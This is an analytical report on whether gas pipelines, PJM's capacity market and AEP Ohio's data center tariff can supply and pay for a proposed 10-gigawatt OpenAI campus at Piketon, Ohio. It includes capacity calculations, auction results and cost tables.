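Some of the gas will leak on its way to the plants, and methane, its main component, warms the climate much more than carbon dioxide does. Eric Gimon of the policy group Energy Innovation estimated that leaks could add the equivalent of 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, more than the roughly 16 to 20 million tons that he and the research firm Rhodium Group expected from the smokestacks. The leak estimate is high. Using methane's warming effect over 20 years, it implies a loss of nearly 4 percent of the gas, while many measurements in Appalachia have found losses nearer 1 percent.

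### The pipelines

The 8-inch gas line that serves the old uranium plant is far too small for the full program. It can carry 19,762 cubic feet a minute, or about 28 million cubic feet a day, enough for a 190-megawatt combined-cycle plant. The full program would need 49 times as much. Even the PORTS Energy Center would need about 13 times as much at full output if it opens with mostly simple-cycle turbines.

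When Gearino wrote in May, nobody had filed plans for a larger line. By autumn, Salley had found a proposal for a 33-mile gas pipeline in Ohio EPA records. The old line runs about 21 miles to the nearest main pipeline, so the new line probably connects to a different, larger main pipeline or takes a longer route around obstacles. Its sponsor, capacity and opening date are not publicly known.

One can estimate how wide the pipe would have to be. The flow through a gas pipeline at given pressures varies roughly as

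flow ∝ D^2.5 / √L

where D is the diameter and L is the length. For a benchmark, Texas Gas Transmission wants to build a 12-mile, 20-inch line to the Miami Fort power plant in southwestern Ohio. According to PolicyRisk's *Company Files for New Ohio Gas Pipeline Expansion* (2026), it would cost $86 million and deliver 265,000 million Btu a day, about 0.26 billion cubic feet. At the same pressures, a 33-mile line would need a diameter of about 28 inches for the first plant alone and about 48 inches for the whole program. The biggest American gas pipelines are usually 42 inches wide. With stronger compressors, a line of that width could probably do the job.

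It may not need to, because the gas plants near Gavin would need a pipeline connection of their own.

The Department of Energy has also mentioned a "new interstate gas pipeline", without naming a company. This could be the same 33-mile line. A pipeline that lies entirely in Ohio still falls under federal rules if it is part of an interstate system, as the Miami Fort line would be. FERC would then have to approve it, and approval would let the pipeline company take easements from unwilling landowners. If the line is purely local, the Ohio Power Siting Board decides. Either review could easily take a year. For gas to arrive before the first plant opens in the third quarter of 2028, the sponsor would need to apply by early 2027.

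A connecting line helps only if the main pipeline has room. The pipeline company TC Energy is expanding its Columbia Gas system by 0.8 billion cubic feet a day, a $1.5 billion project it expects to open in 2030, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal. Compressors and minor changes could raise that to 2 billion cubic feet a day, more than the whole Ohio program would use. But TC Energy has not linked this expansion to Piketon, and the expansion's customer is a utility with a 20-year contract, as Oil & Gas Journal's *TC Energy expanding Columbia Gas system with 800-MMcfd Appalachia Supply project* reported. TC Energy has separately offered up to 500,000 million Btu a day of new capacity in Ohio, about a third of what the program needs, mainly for Columbus, Dayton, Toledo and other industrial centers.

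The large expansion due in 2030 will take about four years from its approval in 2026, with a customer already signed. If the later gas plants need a similar expansion and no one orders it until 2028, the fuel could arrive after the turbines.

### Gas in winter

Gas plants are hardest to keep running in cold weather. Households burn the most gas on the same days that wells and processing equipment freeze. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott knocked out about 47 gigawatts of generation at its peak in PJM's region, and gas plants accounted for about 70 percent of that loss. Some broke down in the cold, while others couldn't get fuel.

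How reliably a plant gets its gas depends on its pipeline contract. Under a "firm" contract, the pipeline company reserves space for the plant's gas every day of the year. An "interruptible" contract is cheaper, but the company can stop deliveries when customers with firm contracts need the space. Many power plants have managed with interruptible service because they ran mostly in summer. Plants that must meet a data center's demand around the clock will need firm service, and ideally they would have firm contracts with gas producers as well.

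Plants with firm gas service can still lose their supply if a pipeline breaks. If a single line fed most of the plants, one rupture or failed compressor station could shut down several gigawatts at once. By comparison, the largest nuclear units that PJM prepares to lose are under 1.5 gigawatts each. Splitting the plants between Piketon and Gavin, on separate pipelines, would reduce that risk.

Operators can also keep fuel oil on site for emergencies. This is routine for a few turbines, but the whole program would burn about 10 million gallons a day, or well over a thousand truckloads, so oil could realistically cover only a day or two for some of the plants. Neither SoftBank nor SB Energy has announced firm gas contracts or oil tanks.

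### The effect on gas prices

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at the groundbreaking that the project would not raise consumers' electricity or gas bills. Mike Hogan, a former gas plant developer now at the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, told Gearino there was a "Sherman tank-sized hole" in that idea. A developer can pay for its own pipes and wires, but it buys gas in the same market as everyone else in the region.

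Hogan is right about the mechanism, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The program would use a little over 1 percent of American gas production and about 4 percent of Appalachia's. Appalachian gas has usually sold at a discount because the region can produce more gas than its pipelines can carry away. A big new customer close to the wells would shrink that discount. Producers would respond by drilling more, so the price increase should be greatest in the first few years and on cold days, when extra supply is hardest to find.

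Ohio uses a little under 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so a price increase of 10 cents per million Btu would cost its consumers about $150 million a year. Electricity would also cost more, since gas plants often set the wholesale price in PJM.

Canceling the gas plants would not remove this pressure if OpenAI's computers ran anyway, because many of the plants that replaced them would be older gas plants that burn more fuel per megawatt-hour.

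## Whether the regional grid has room for the campus

At full power, the campus would add about 6 percent to peak demand on PJM's grid. The newest forecast, in PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), puts that peak at 171.9 gigawatts for the year starting in June 2029.

The campus would be a far larger share of the local utility's load. AEP Ohio delivers very roughly 50 terawatt-hours a year, which suggests that its customers' demand peaks at 9 or 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's buildings could about double that peak. In January PJM cut its summer 2031 demand forecast for AEP's whole PJM territory, which spans several states, by 3.7 gigawatts, or 10.4 percent, Utility Dive reported. The campus would equal nearly a third of the roughly 32 gigawatts still forecast.

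PJM doesn't have the spare power plants it would need to absorb another 6 percent of demand, and it failed to buy as much capacity as it wanted in each of its last two auctions.

### How PJM secures supply

PJM can't order anyone to build a power plant. It works out how much capacity the region will need and pays owners to have it ready:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of the year in question.
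2. It adds a reserve margin for breakdowns and extreme weather, large enough that a shortage should occur no more than once in ten years. For 2029/30 the margin is 20.4 percent, according to slides that PJM (2026) presented in August.
3. It converts the total into accredited capacity, which counts each plant only for what it is likely to deliver when supply is tightest. The average plant in the region counts for about 77 percent of its nameplate capacity.
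4. It holds an auction in which owners offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every winner the same price. Winners must be available in an emergency or pay a penalty.

For 2029/30 the sum is

requirement = 171,916 MW × 1.204 × 0.7668 ≈ 158,700 MW

PJM multiplies the last two numbers together and gets 0.9232. Each extra gigawatt of peak demand therefore obliges the region to find about 0.92 gigawatts of accredited capacity. (The factor is below one only because accreditation has already marked the plants down. In nameplate terms it is 1.2 gigawatts.)

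### The shortfall in the July auction

On 14 July 2026, PJM announced the results of its capacity auction for June 2028 through May 2029. It needed 156,013 megawatts of accredited capacity and got 149,182, including plants that some utilities commit to their own customers outside the auction. That left it 6,831 megawatts short, with a reserve margin of 14.7 percent instead of 20, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The previous auction fell 6,516 megawatts short. PJM (2026) said in its announcement that these were the first auctions in its history in which the region as a whole missed the target.

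The auction price reached its legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, but new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts. The two previous auctions drew 2,668 and 774 megawatts, according to Power Magazine, so new supply has been shrinking while prices stayed near their limit. S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms* (2026) concluded that even the highest permitted price had not attracted enough generation. Part of the reason is probably that PJM held the July auction about 23 months before the delivery year, and a combined-cycle plant takes longer than that to build.

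PJM points out that a shortage on paper doesn't have to mean blackouts. It would run the grid with thinner reserves and more risk.

PJM attributes most of the recent growth in its forecast to data centers and other large customers. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest capacity auction, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). PJM thinks data center demand could grow by another 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

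The next auction, for 2029/30, should run from 9 to 15 December. If it brings in only as much accredited capacity as the last one, the shortfall will grow to 9.5 gigawatts. The shortfall could easily be larger, because PJM has since reduced the capacity it credits to gas plants.

Southern Ohio's part of the grid is also getting tighter. For 2029/30, PJM will for the first time set a separate capacity requirement for "PJM West", the large western area that includes AEP's territory. PJM does this when the power an area could import in an emergency falls below 115 percent of what it might need to import. PJM attributes the change to large increases in the area's forecast summer and winter peak demand.

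Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserves. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that the model's errors cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, the true shortage may be smaller than the official one. But PJM's numbers still determine how much capacity the region buys and how much capacity the campus's gas plants will be credited with.

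### Pike County in the forecast

None of these shortfalls includes the full campus's demand. The 2029/30 peak comes from PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026), which came out in January, two months before the Department of Energy announced the project.

Utilities tell PJM about large new customers each September, and PJM decides how much of their demand to add to its forecast. In *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), its request for the January forecast, AEP said it would count only customers who had signed agreements. The forecast could therefore include the first 800 megawatts at Piketon if SB Energy had signed with AEP by September 2025, but it almost certainly leaves out the other 9 gigawatts or so.

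PJM has become stricter about such requests. It lowered its near-term load forecast in January partly because of tighter vetting, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*. In slides presented in February, PJM (2026) explains that it sorted projects into "firm" and "non-firm" and assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand. It also assumed that the data center then uses 70 percent of its final capacity, unless the utility can justify another figure. By default, PJM would therefore count a finished 10-gigawatt campus as 7 gigawatts.

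The campus could first appear in the forecast due in January 2027. According to *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026), utilities had to submit their requests for that forecast in September 2026, and PJM planned to settle the final adjustments in November and December. On the new request form, utilities report each project's stage and financial commitments. The August leases should help the campus on those points, though AEP's own test is whether the customer has signed with AEP. If PJM accepts the load, it would probably spread most of it over 2029 to 2032, and would first buy capacity for the campus in the 2030/31 auction.

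Large customers in Ohio suspect that AEP's forecasts are too high. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) argued in February that AEP Ohio was using its special data center rate to raise its forecast by over 40 percent per data center, and that this leads to overbuilding. For Piketon, leaving the campus's load out of the forecast for too long is at least as big a risk. PJM has already held its auctions for the period through May 2029, when OpenAI expects its first 800 megawatts, and the December auction covers the year in which AEP's high-voltage lines should open.

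### "An electron for an electron"

SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, has promised to "generate an electron for an electron". No power company can match individual electrons, so he must mean either that the plants will produce as much energy over a year as the campus uses, or that they will add as much dependable capacity as it requires. If the campus draws 10 gigawatts, the 9.2-gigawatt gas program is too small to do either.

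A constant 10-gigawatt load uses 87.6 terawatt-hours a year. Gas plants totaling 9.2 gigawatts would produce 80.6 terawatt-hours if they never stopped. Maintenance and breakdowns limit a well-run combined-cycle plant to about 90 percent availability, which lowers the total to 72.5 terawatt-hours. Other plants in the region would have to supply the remaining 15.1 terawatt-hours, or 17 percent of the campus's use.

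The plants might also generate much less than they could. American combined-cycle plants have averaged a bit under 60 percent of full output in recent years. At 60 percent, the gas program would produce 48 terawatt-hours, little more than half of what the campus uses. The simple-cycle turbines that probably make up most of the PORTS Energy Center would normally run far less than that. OpenAI's electricity would then come largely from elsewhere, but this wouldn't threaten the power supply, since PJM would idle the plants only when cheaper ones were available.

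The most favorable assumption is that cooling needs very little power. At Baxtel's overhead figure of 4 percent, the campus would draw 8.3 gigawatts and use about 73 terawatt-hours a year, almost exactly what the gas plants could produce at 90 percent availability. Sathe's promise could therefore hold for annual energy use if the campus is unusually efficient and the plants run nearly all the time.

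### Accredited capacity

The capacity test is harder to pass and matters more for reliability. Other customers need the campus's plants to run during a January cold snap rather than on a mild April night, because in a cold snap the computers are drawing full power and the region has no spare generating capacity.

PJM rates plants by effective load carrying capability (ELCC). It simulates many combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns, and compares how much each type of plant reduces shortages with how much a perfectly reliable plant would. In PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, a combined-cycle gas plant counts for 75 percent of its capacity, a simple-cycle turbine for 59 percent, and a nuclear plant for 96 percent. Solar panels that track the sun count for only 7 percent, which suggests that PJM expects most shortages on dark winter mornings and evenings,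 when gas plants also perform worst.

If the 9.2-gigawatt program consisted only of combined-cycle plants, it would add 6.9 gigawatts of accredited capacity, but a 10-gigawatt load raises the region's requirement by 9.23 gigawatts. The gap is 2.3 gigawatts, more than four times the new capacity the whole region secured in July. Closing it would take another 3.1 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants, costing about $11 billion at the program's average price.

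If the first 1.77 gigawatts are simple-cycle, the gap widens to 2.6 gigawatts. PJM rates simple-cycle turbines that can also burn oil at 76 percent, so oil tanks at the PORTS Energy Center would add 0.3 gigawatts of accredited capacity without more turbines.

Higher ratings could not fulfil the promise for a 10-gigawatt load, because PJM would have to rate the gas plants at 100 percent, and for now it is lowering their ratings. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings* put combined-cycle plants at 73 percent in 2030/31 and 2031/32, and simple-cycle turbines at 56 percent, though the figures for these later years are only indicative.

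The 6.9 gigawatts would be enough if the campus drew 7.5 gigawatts when the region is short of power. That is 75 percent of its full load, slightly more than the 70 percent PJM assumes by default. PJM could therefore count the project as fully supplied even though the region would be 2.3 gigawatts short if the campus ran at full power. The factor of 0.92 may also be too low for a data center. PJM applies it to the summer peak, and most customers use less power in winter, but the campus would draw nearly as much in January as in July.

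Load and generation are closer to matching in PJM's October study agreement, which lists about 9.57 gigawatts of data center load and 10.2 gigawatts of gas. The table also covers the first 5 gigawatts of the campus, or roughly the first nine buildings. It assumes 90 percent availability, 2029/30 ratings and combined-cycle plants, except for the PORTS Energy Center, which it treats as simple-cycle.

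| | Full campus, planned gas program | Full campus, PJM study figures | First 5 GW, half the gas program | First 5 GW, PORTS Energy Center only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 10 GW | 9.57 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| Gas nameplate | 9.2 GW | 10.2 GW | 4.6 GW | 1.77 GW |
| Energy used in a year | 87.6 TWh | 83.8 TWh | 43.8 TWh | 43.8 TWh |
| Energy the plants could produce | 72.5 TWh | 80.4 TWh | 36.3 TWh | 14.0 TWh |
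| **Energy gap** | **15.1 TWh** | **3.4 TWh** | **7.5 TWh** | **29.8 TWh** |
| Accredited capacity required | 9.2 GW | 8.8 GW | 4.6 GW | 4.6 GW |
| Accredited capacity of the plants | 6.9 GW | 7.7 GW | 3.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| **Capacity gap** | **2.3 GW** | **1.2 GW** | **1.2 GW** | **3.6 GW** |

The campus may burden the grid more when it is half-built than when it is finished. The last column matters most because it could well describe 2030. AEP plans to have its high-voltage lines in service by then, and several buildings should be finished, but combined-cycle plants that don't yet have a permit application are unlikely to open before about the end of 2031. A 5-gigawatt campus with only the first gas plant running would add 3.6 gigawatts to the region's shortage, more than half of PJM's July shortfall.

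### Connecting the gas plants

New power plants normally reach PJM's grid through a queue, which PJM now processes in groups called "cycles". A developer applies with a deposit and proof that it controls the site. PJM models the whole group, identifies the lines and substations the new plants would overload, and divides the cost of the upgrades among the developers. Developers can then stay or drop out, and PJM repeats the study with the remaining projects. Developers that reach the end sign a connection agreement and pay their share. PJM adopted this process to clear a backlog of projects, many of them solar farms. It is also working with Google's Tapestry project to shorten the studies with AI.

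FERC approved PJM's Expedited Interconnection Track as a temporary, quicker route for large plants. It takes up to ten projects that have a state's sponsorship and are ready to build. Ohio could have sponsored the Piketon plants for this track but chose the state agreement approach, which lets the plants bypass the queue. Neither SoftBank nor SB Energy has announced an application through the ordinary cycle or the expedited track.

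If FERC rejects the October study agreement, the developers will probably have to apply through one of the other routes, and the PORTS Energy Center would be hard to open in the third quarter of 2028. Even if FERC accepts it, the developers still need PJM to finish the study and sign connection agreements. A planned plant generally has to be well advanced in PJM's studies before it can bid in a capacity auction, so the Piketon plants probably won't be in the December auction.

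### Plants on the grid and plants behind the meter

Other Ohio developers are avoiding PJM altogether. The larger of the two behind-the-meter plants that the state approved in November, the Fairfield Energy Center at Millersport, will back up its 1,350 megawatts of gas with a 1,040-megawatt battery, according to Pickerington Online. The battery is presumably there because an isolated data center can't draw power from the grid. If a turbine trips, something on the site has to replace its output within a fraction of a second.

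A large load needs more generating capacity if it is cut off from the grid. An isolated 10-gigawatt campus powered by 640-megawatt combined-cycle units would need 16 of them running. If each unit were out of order 5 percent of the time, a campus with only 16 would have at least one broken more than half the time. To limit shortages to one day in ten years, it would need 22 units, or about 14 gigawatts. On the grid, 12.3 gigawatts would be enough by PJM's ratings. The 14-gigawatt estimate is also low, because it leaves out planned maintenance and cold snaps that stop several units at once.

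With a grid connection, SB Energy's partners don't need those extra plants, because the rest of the region provides the backup. In return, SB Energy has promised other customers the plants' spare output, but there would be none at full load.

A data center with a behind-the-meter plant can't make a shortage worse for PJM's other customers, but the plant still competes for turbines and gas. A plant for the general public would help those customers most, but Ohio has had very few of those. In August the siting board approved Chestnut Run, a 1,300-megawatt gas plant that Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026) described as the state's first in seven years not meant for a data center. At PJM's rating for combined-cycle plants, it would take more than two plants of that size just to fill the gap that the finished campus would leave.

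### Rules for large loads

PJM has no general rule requiring data centers to supply their own power plants. Utilities connect customers who pay, and PJM has to plan for the resulting demand.

The market monitor thinks this is a mistake. It has long argued that PJM should connect large data centers only when the region has enough capacity to serve them, which would in practice push them to bring new generation. In November it joined state ratepayer advocates in asking PJM to postpone the December auction until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). On 27 November the consumer advocates of Ohio and four other states took the request to FERC, objecting to buying capacity for data centers that may never exist (Liu, 2026,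 *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

The proposal to leave planned data centers out of the auction's demand forecast has some merit, because when supply is already exhausted, adding demand keeps the price at the cap without producing any more plants in time. But some of the data centers will certainly be built, and if they connect without PJM having bought capacity for them, reserves will shrink for everyone. The proposal therefore only makes sense together with a rule that these customers wait, bring their own supply or accept interruptions.

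PJM's plan has elements of all three. Its chief executive, David Mills, said after the July auction that "demand for electricity continues to grow faster than electricity supply", and that PJM wanted to add generation quickly and manage demand growth. In June PJM began matching large customers with companies that would build new plants, storage or other supply for them under contracts often lasting ten years or more. The Piketon gas plants have no announced buyer, so they would be well suited to such a contract with OpenAI.

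Under PJM's "Connect and Manage" approach, a large new customer could connect before the region has enough capacity for it, but would have to reduce its demand when supplies ran short. A customer that brought enough new generation of its own would have a strong case for being exempt. The finished campus would bring about three-quarters of the generation it needs, leaving roughly 2.5 gigawatts of its load, or four of the 17 buildings, uncovered. PJM's board proposed its curtailment plan in July, together with an emergency purchase of power plants. *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected FERC's response to affect how quickly developers build data centers and who bears the risk of shortages.

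Data center companies want quick connections but don't want to be the first to have their power cut. In 2025 they opposed an earlier PJM idea that could have made interruptible service mandatory for new large loads, arguing that it discriminated against them. SB Energy hasn't publicly asked for either arrangement. Sathe says the project will supply its own power and pay for its own lines, in which case it shouldn't need either one.

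The emergency purchase, or "backstop", would give new plants contracts of up to 15 years. PJM's existing rules require such a purchase if three auctions in a row miss the reserve target by more than one percentage point. July's auction was the second miss, so a third in December would trigger it. Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on 31 July to approve a one-time auction in the autumn. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the auction, which should have opened on 30 September.

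A 15-year backstop contract would appeal to the owner of the Piketon plants. But PJM wants the backstop to fill a shortage that exists even without the campus, and the same turbine can't cover both that shortage and OpenAI's new demand. If the plants win backstop contracts, SB Energy can no longer fairly count them as the campus's own supply.

### Cutting demand in an emergency

The Department of Energy has promised that the campus will cut its power use or supply backup power in emergencies. A fact sheet mentions this only briefly, but it could help the region more than the brief mention suggests.

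When supplies run low, PJM follows a series of steps described in its training slides (PJM, 2025). It first issues alerts and warnings so that plant owners can prepare. It then calls on customers who are paid to reduce their demand, and orders power plants to run at their emergency maximum. It can also lower the voltage slightly to reduce consumption. It orders a "manual load dump" only after these steps. Utilities then cut off customers, usually a group of neighborhoods at a time.

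A campus that reduced its demand early could spare many of those neighborhoods. One building at full load draws about as much power as 480,000 average homes. If OpenAI could reliably shed 2.5 gigawatts whenever PJM asked, the finished campus's capacity gap would close without another power plant. That is a very large commitment, though. In the July auction, all the customers in PJM's region who offered to cut their demand offered a combined 7.7 gigawatts.

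Cutting power use during grid emergencies might disrupt OpenAI's work only modestly. If emergencies lasted 50 hours a year, a cut of 2.5 gigawatts would reduce the campus's yearly electricity use by 125 gigawatt-hours, or 0.14 percent. OpenAI could pause the training of new models, which can resume from a saved copy, or send users' requests to data centers in other regions. Cutting the power used to serve those requests would be harder if the other data centers were also full.

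Backup power is less promising. Air permits usually restrict how long emergency diesel generators may run, and batteries last a few hours. In its preliminary ratings, PJM counts a four-hour battery at 57 percent of its capacity in 2029/30 but only 34 percent two years later, presumably because it expects longer shortages. During a cold snap of several days, the campus would need to turn computers off or have a large supply of fuel.

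The promise also lacks the details PJM would need to rely on it. The department did not specify the number of megawatts, the notice period or the maximum length of a cut. It made the promise in March, five months before OpenAI, which will decide what the computers do, signed its leases. To count the reduction as capacity, PJM would need a customer or its agent to commit to a specific amount and face penalties for failing to deliver. Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has announced such a commitment.

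## Who pays for the power supply

SB Energy, OpenAI and the Energy Department have all promised that Ohio households will not pay to supply the campus with electricity. AEP Ohio's data center tariff already makes part of that promise enforceable. The terms that would keep the cost of unused high-voltage lines off other customers' bills are still undisclosed. No agreement between SB Energy and AEP can stop the campus from pushing up regional power and gas prices.

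### The promise

In March the Department of Energy listed three commitments. SB Energy would pay for AEP's $4.2 billion of new lines and substations, the two companies "will agree to a dedicated data center rate structure", and the project would pay whether or not it used the power. The department also said energy prices would fall.

In August, OpenAI stated the first commitment more broadly, writing that SB Energy will pay "the full cost" of the grid upgrades and lines the data center needs, and that none of that cost will shift to ratepayers in Ohio or the wider region. That wording also covers the $156.6 million connection for the first 800 megawatts, which is separate from the $4.2 billion. AEP Ohio likewise wrote that the customer is committed to paying for further upgrades in Pike, Scioto and Lawrence counties.

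In a more cautious March release, AEP Ohio said SB Energy's payment would "help avoid increases" in transmission rates and left the "proposed cost-recovery approach" to later regulatory filings.

The Energy Department says the project follows President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the technology companies that signed it, including Amazon and Google, agreed to negotiate dedicated rates with utilities and states and to pay for their data centers' electricity and infrastructure. The pledge is voluntary, so any enforceable obligations have to come from tariffs, contracts and regulators' orders.

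### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

A tariff is a utility's published list of prices and conditions, and it binds both the utility and its customers once the regulator approves it. PUCO (2025), the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered AEP Ohio to create one for data centers on 9 July 2025, after what JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* describes as a contentious 14-month case. It applies to new data center loads above 25 megawatts, so every building at Piketon would fall under it. The main terms are:

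- **Minimum payment.** The customer pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity it contracted for, even if it uses less. The law firm Vorys notes that the earlier minimum was 65 percent.
- **Contract length.** The minimum applies for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. That includes a period of up to four years in which the contracted capacity can climb in steps.
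- **Collateral.** The customer has to prove that it is financially viable, and a weaker company has to put up security.
- **Exit fee.** A customer that cancels or can't meet its obligations owes a fee.

Large customers pay one charge for the energy they consume, in megawatt-hours, and another for the highest power they draw, in megawatts. The 85 percent minimum applies to the second charge, which pays for wires. AEP describes the minimum as a share of the energy a customer has subscribed to use, but EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, more exactly calls it a minimum monthly "billing demand". AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so it can't use the tariff to charge anyone for one.

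A dedicated rate would therefore cover the transmission lines but not the power plants, although the Energy Department said it would make the project pay for "new power plants and transmission lines". The money for the plants has to come from Japan's loans and whoever buys the output. If the computers never arrive, the plants' owner should bear the loss, because Ohio's utilities can't add the cost of an unneeded plant to their rates.

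Ohio lawmakers have made an exception before. In 2019, they required electricity customers across the state to cover losses at the coal stations that OVEC built to supply the uranium plant. The legislature repealed the charge in 2025.

AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, all backed the tariff. The Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says that an alternative from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would have moved more costs onto household bills.

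The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the data center tariff, calling it discriminatory and not supported by enough evidence in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025). Its expert witness testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025).

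A minimum payment for data centers could cost other customers money, probably through its effect on demand forecasts. A signed contract with a large minimum makes future demand look certain, so AEP builds more lines and PJM buys more power plant capacity, and all customers share much of that spending. The association also pointed out that AEP credits contractual minimums with raising its revenue. When a data center pays more toward existing lines, it leaves less for everyone else to pay, but the added revenue also gives AEP a reason to welcome large contracts even when the customer might not need all the power.

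### An 800-megawatt customer that uses half

Suppose SB Energy contracts for 800 megawatts under this tariff and the computers never draw more than 400.

1. The minimum billing demand is 0.85 × 800 = 680 megawatts.
2. Actual demand is lower, at 400 megawatts, so AEP Ohio bills for 680.
3. SB Energy pays for 280 megawatts it doesn't use, and its wires cost 1.7 times as much per megawatt used as they would without the minimum.

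Under the old 65 percent minimum, AEP would have billed for at least 520 megawatts. If the campus drew 720 megawatts, the minimum would not affect the bill, because actual demand would be higher.

At an assumed charge of $7 per kilowatt per month, a round figure that is plausible for transmission in AEP's territory, the bill for 680 megawatts would be $57 million a year, compared with $34 million for 400 megawatts. The electricity itself, at a steady 400 megawatts and $50 per megawatt-hour, would cost another $175 million a year, and the minimum payment doesn't apply to any of that. If SB Energy switched the computers off, it would still owe the $57 million but could stop buying power, unless it had signed a separate contract with a supplier.

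SB Energy may have to pay such minimum charges before it collects any rent. OpenAI pays only for finished capacity, so if AEP's connection is ready in December 2027 and the first building opens a year later, SB Energy would have to cover the charges for that year.

### What AEP and SB Energy have signed

By late October the two companies had evidently signed an agreement covering the whole campus. AEP said its contracted large loads had risen 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of SB Energy's 10.4-gigawatt project, according to Howland (2026) in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*. The Ohio campus accounts for about two-thirds of that increase.

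AEP has previously counted both full service agreements and shorter letters of agreement as contracted load, so the announcement is good evidence of a commitment but doesn't show much about how strong that commitment is. If the tariff's 85 percent minimum applied to all 10.4 gigawatts, SB Energy would owe wires charges on at least 8.84 gigawatts, but it might owe nothing for later buildings if the agreement lets it commit to one building at a time.

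SB Energy could also get special terms. Ohio law lets a utility and a large customer agree on a "reasonable arrangement" that differs from the ordinary tariff, if the utilities commission approves it. The dedicated rate that the Energy Department announced could take that form. The Consumers' Counsel and the manufacturers could intervene in the application, though companies often ask the commission to keep prices confidential.

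| Instrument | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's data center tariff | Wires charges for up to 12 years | Approved in July 2025 |
| AEP's agreement for 10.4 GW | Probably wires charges | Signed, according to AEP; terms undisclosed |
| Dedicated rate for the campus | The $4.2 billion, according to the Energy Department | Promised in March; terms undisclosed |
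| PJM study agreement | Study of the lines, plants and load, not construction | Signed; pending at FERC |
| Ohio's acceptance of the lines' cost | Keeps the cost away from other states | Pending; depends on PJM's study |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | All of the project's power costs, in principle | Voluntary |

The condition in the fifth row, that "the state agrees to assume the cost" (PJM, *The State Agreement Approach*, 2025), protects customers in Pennsylvania or New Jersey, not Ohio. A state usually raises such money from its own electricity customers, so Ohio would need a second agreement, with SB Energy, to pass the whole cost on to the company.

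### Lines left idle

AEP plans to finish its first 765-kilovolt lines around 2029, three years before the last of OpenAI's buildings is due. If the campus stops growing in between, someone will still have to pay for the lines.

At the $7 charge used above, AEP would have to bill the campus for 6.5 gigawatts to recover the yearly cost of the $4.2 billion of lines. This simple estimate assumes that interest, profit, taxes, depreciation and upkeep on a new line come to 13 percent of its price each year, which is typical for an American utility. For these lines, that is $546 million a year.

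| Outcome | Demand AEP bills | Charges per year | Compared with the lines' yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 buildings draw 10 GW | 10 GW | $840 million | $290 million more |
| SB Energy is bound for 10.4 GW but uses half | 8.84 GW | $743 million | $200 million more |
| Nine buildings open, with no obligation for the rest | 5.3 GW | $445 million | $100 million less |
| Only the first 800 MW opens, half used | 0.68 GW | $57 million | $490 million less |

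The campus uses about the same amount of power in the second and third outcomes, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the contract. For other customers, the most important terms are therefore how much capacity SB Energy must commit to before AEP starts building and how much collateral backs that commitment.

AEP could limit the risk by delaying the second and third lines until more buildings are under way. It could also ask SB Energy to pay $4.2 billion in cash up front, which would leave AEP no construction costs to recover and protect other customers even if the campus failed. AEP Ohio's mention of a "cost-recovery approach" suggests a different plan, in which AEP invests the money and SB Energy repays it over time. In October, AEP also raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion, partly for transmission to serve data centers. If that plan includes the Piketon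 lines, AEP's customers depend on SB Energy staying solvent for decades.

The tariff's 12 years would not be long enough to recover the cost of the transmission lines. The lines last around 50 years, so after 12 years AEP would have written off only about a quarter of their cost, leaving about $3.2 billion. OpenAI's 20-year lease makes it likely that someone will still be using the power then, but OpenAI's obligation under the lease is to SB Energy, not AEP.

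Any shortfall could reach households through AEP Ohio's basic transmission cost rider, a line on the bill that passes on transmission charges under federal rates. Customers can't avoid the rider by choosing another electricity supplier, a rule the Ohio Supreme Court upheld in 2025 (Court News Ohio, *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*). AEP Ohio (2026) still listed the rider in its September tariff book. Regulators could make AEP's shareholders absorb the cost of an unused line, but utilities usually recover money they spent in good faith.

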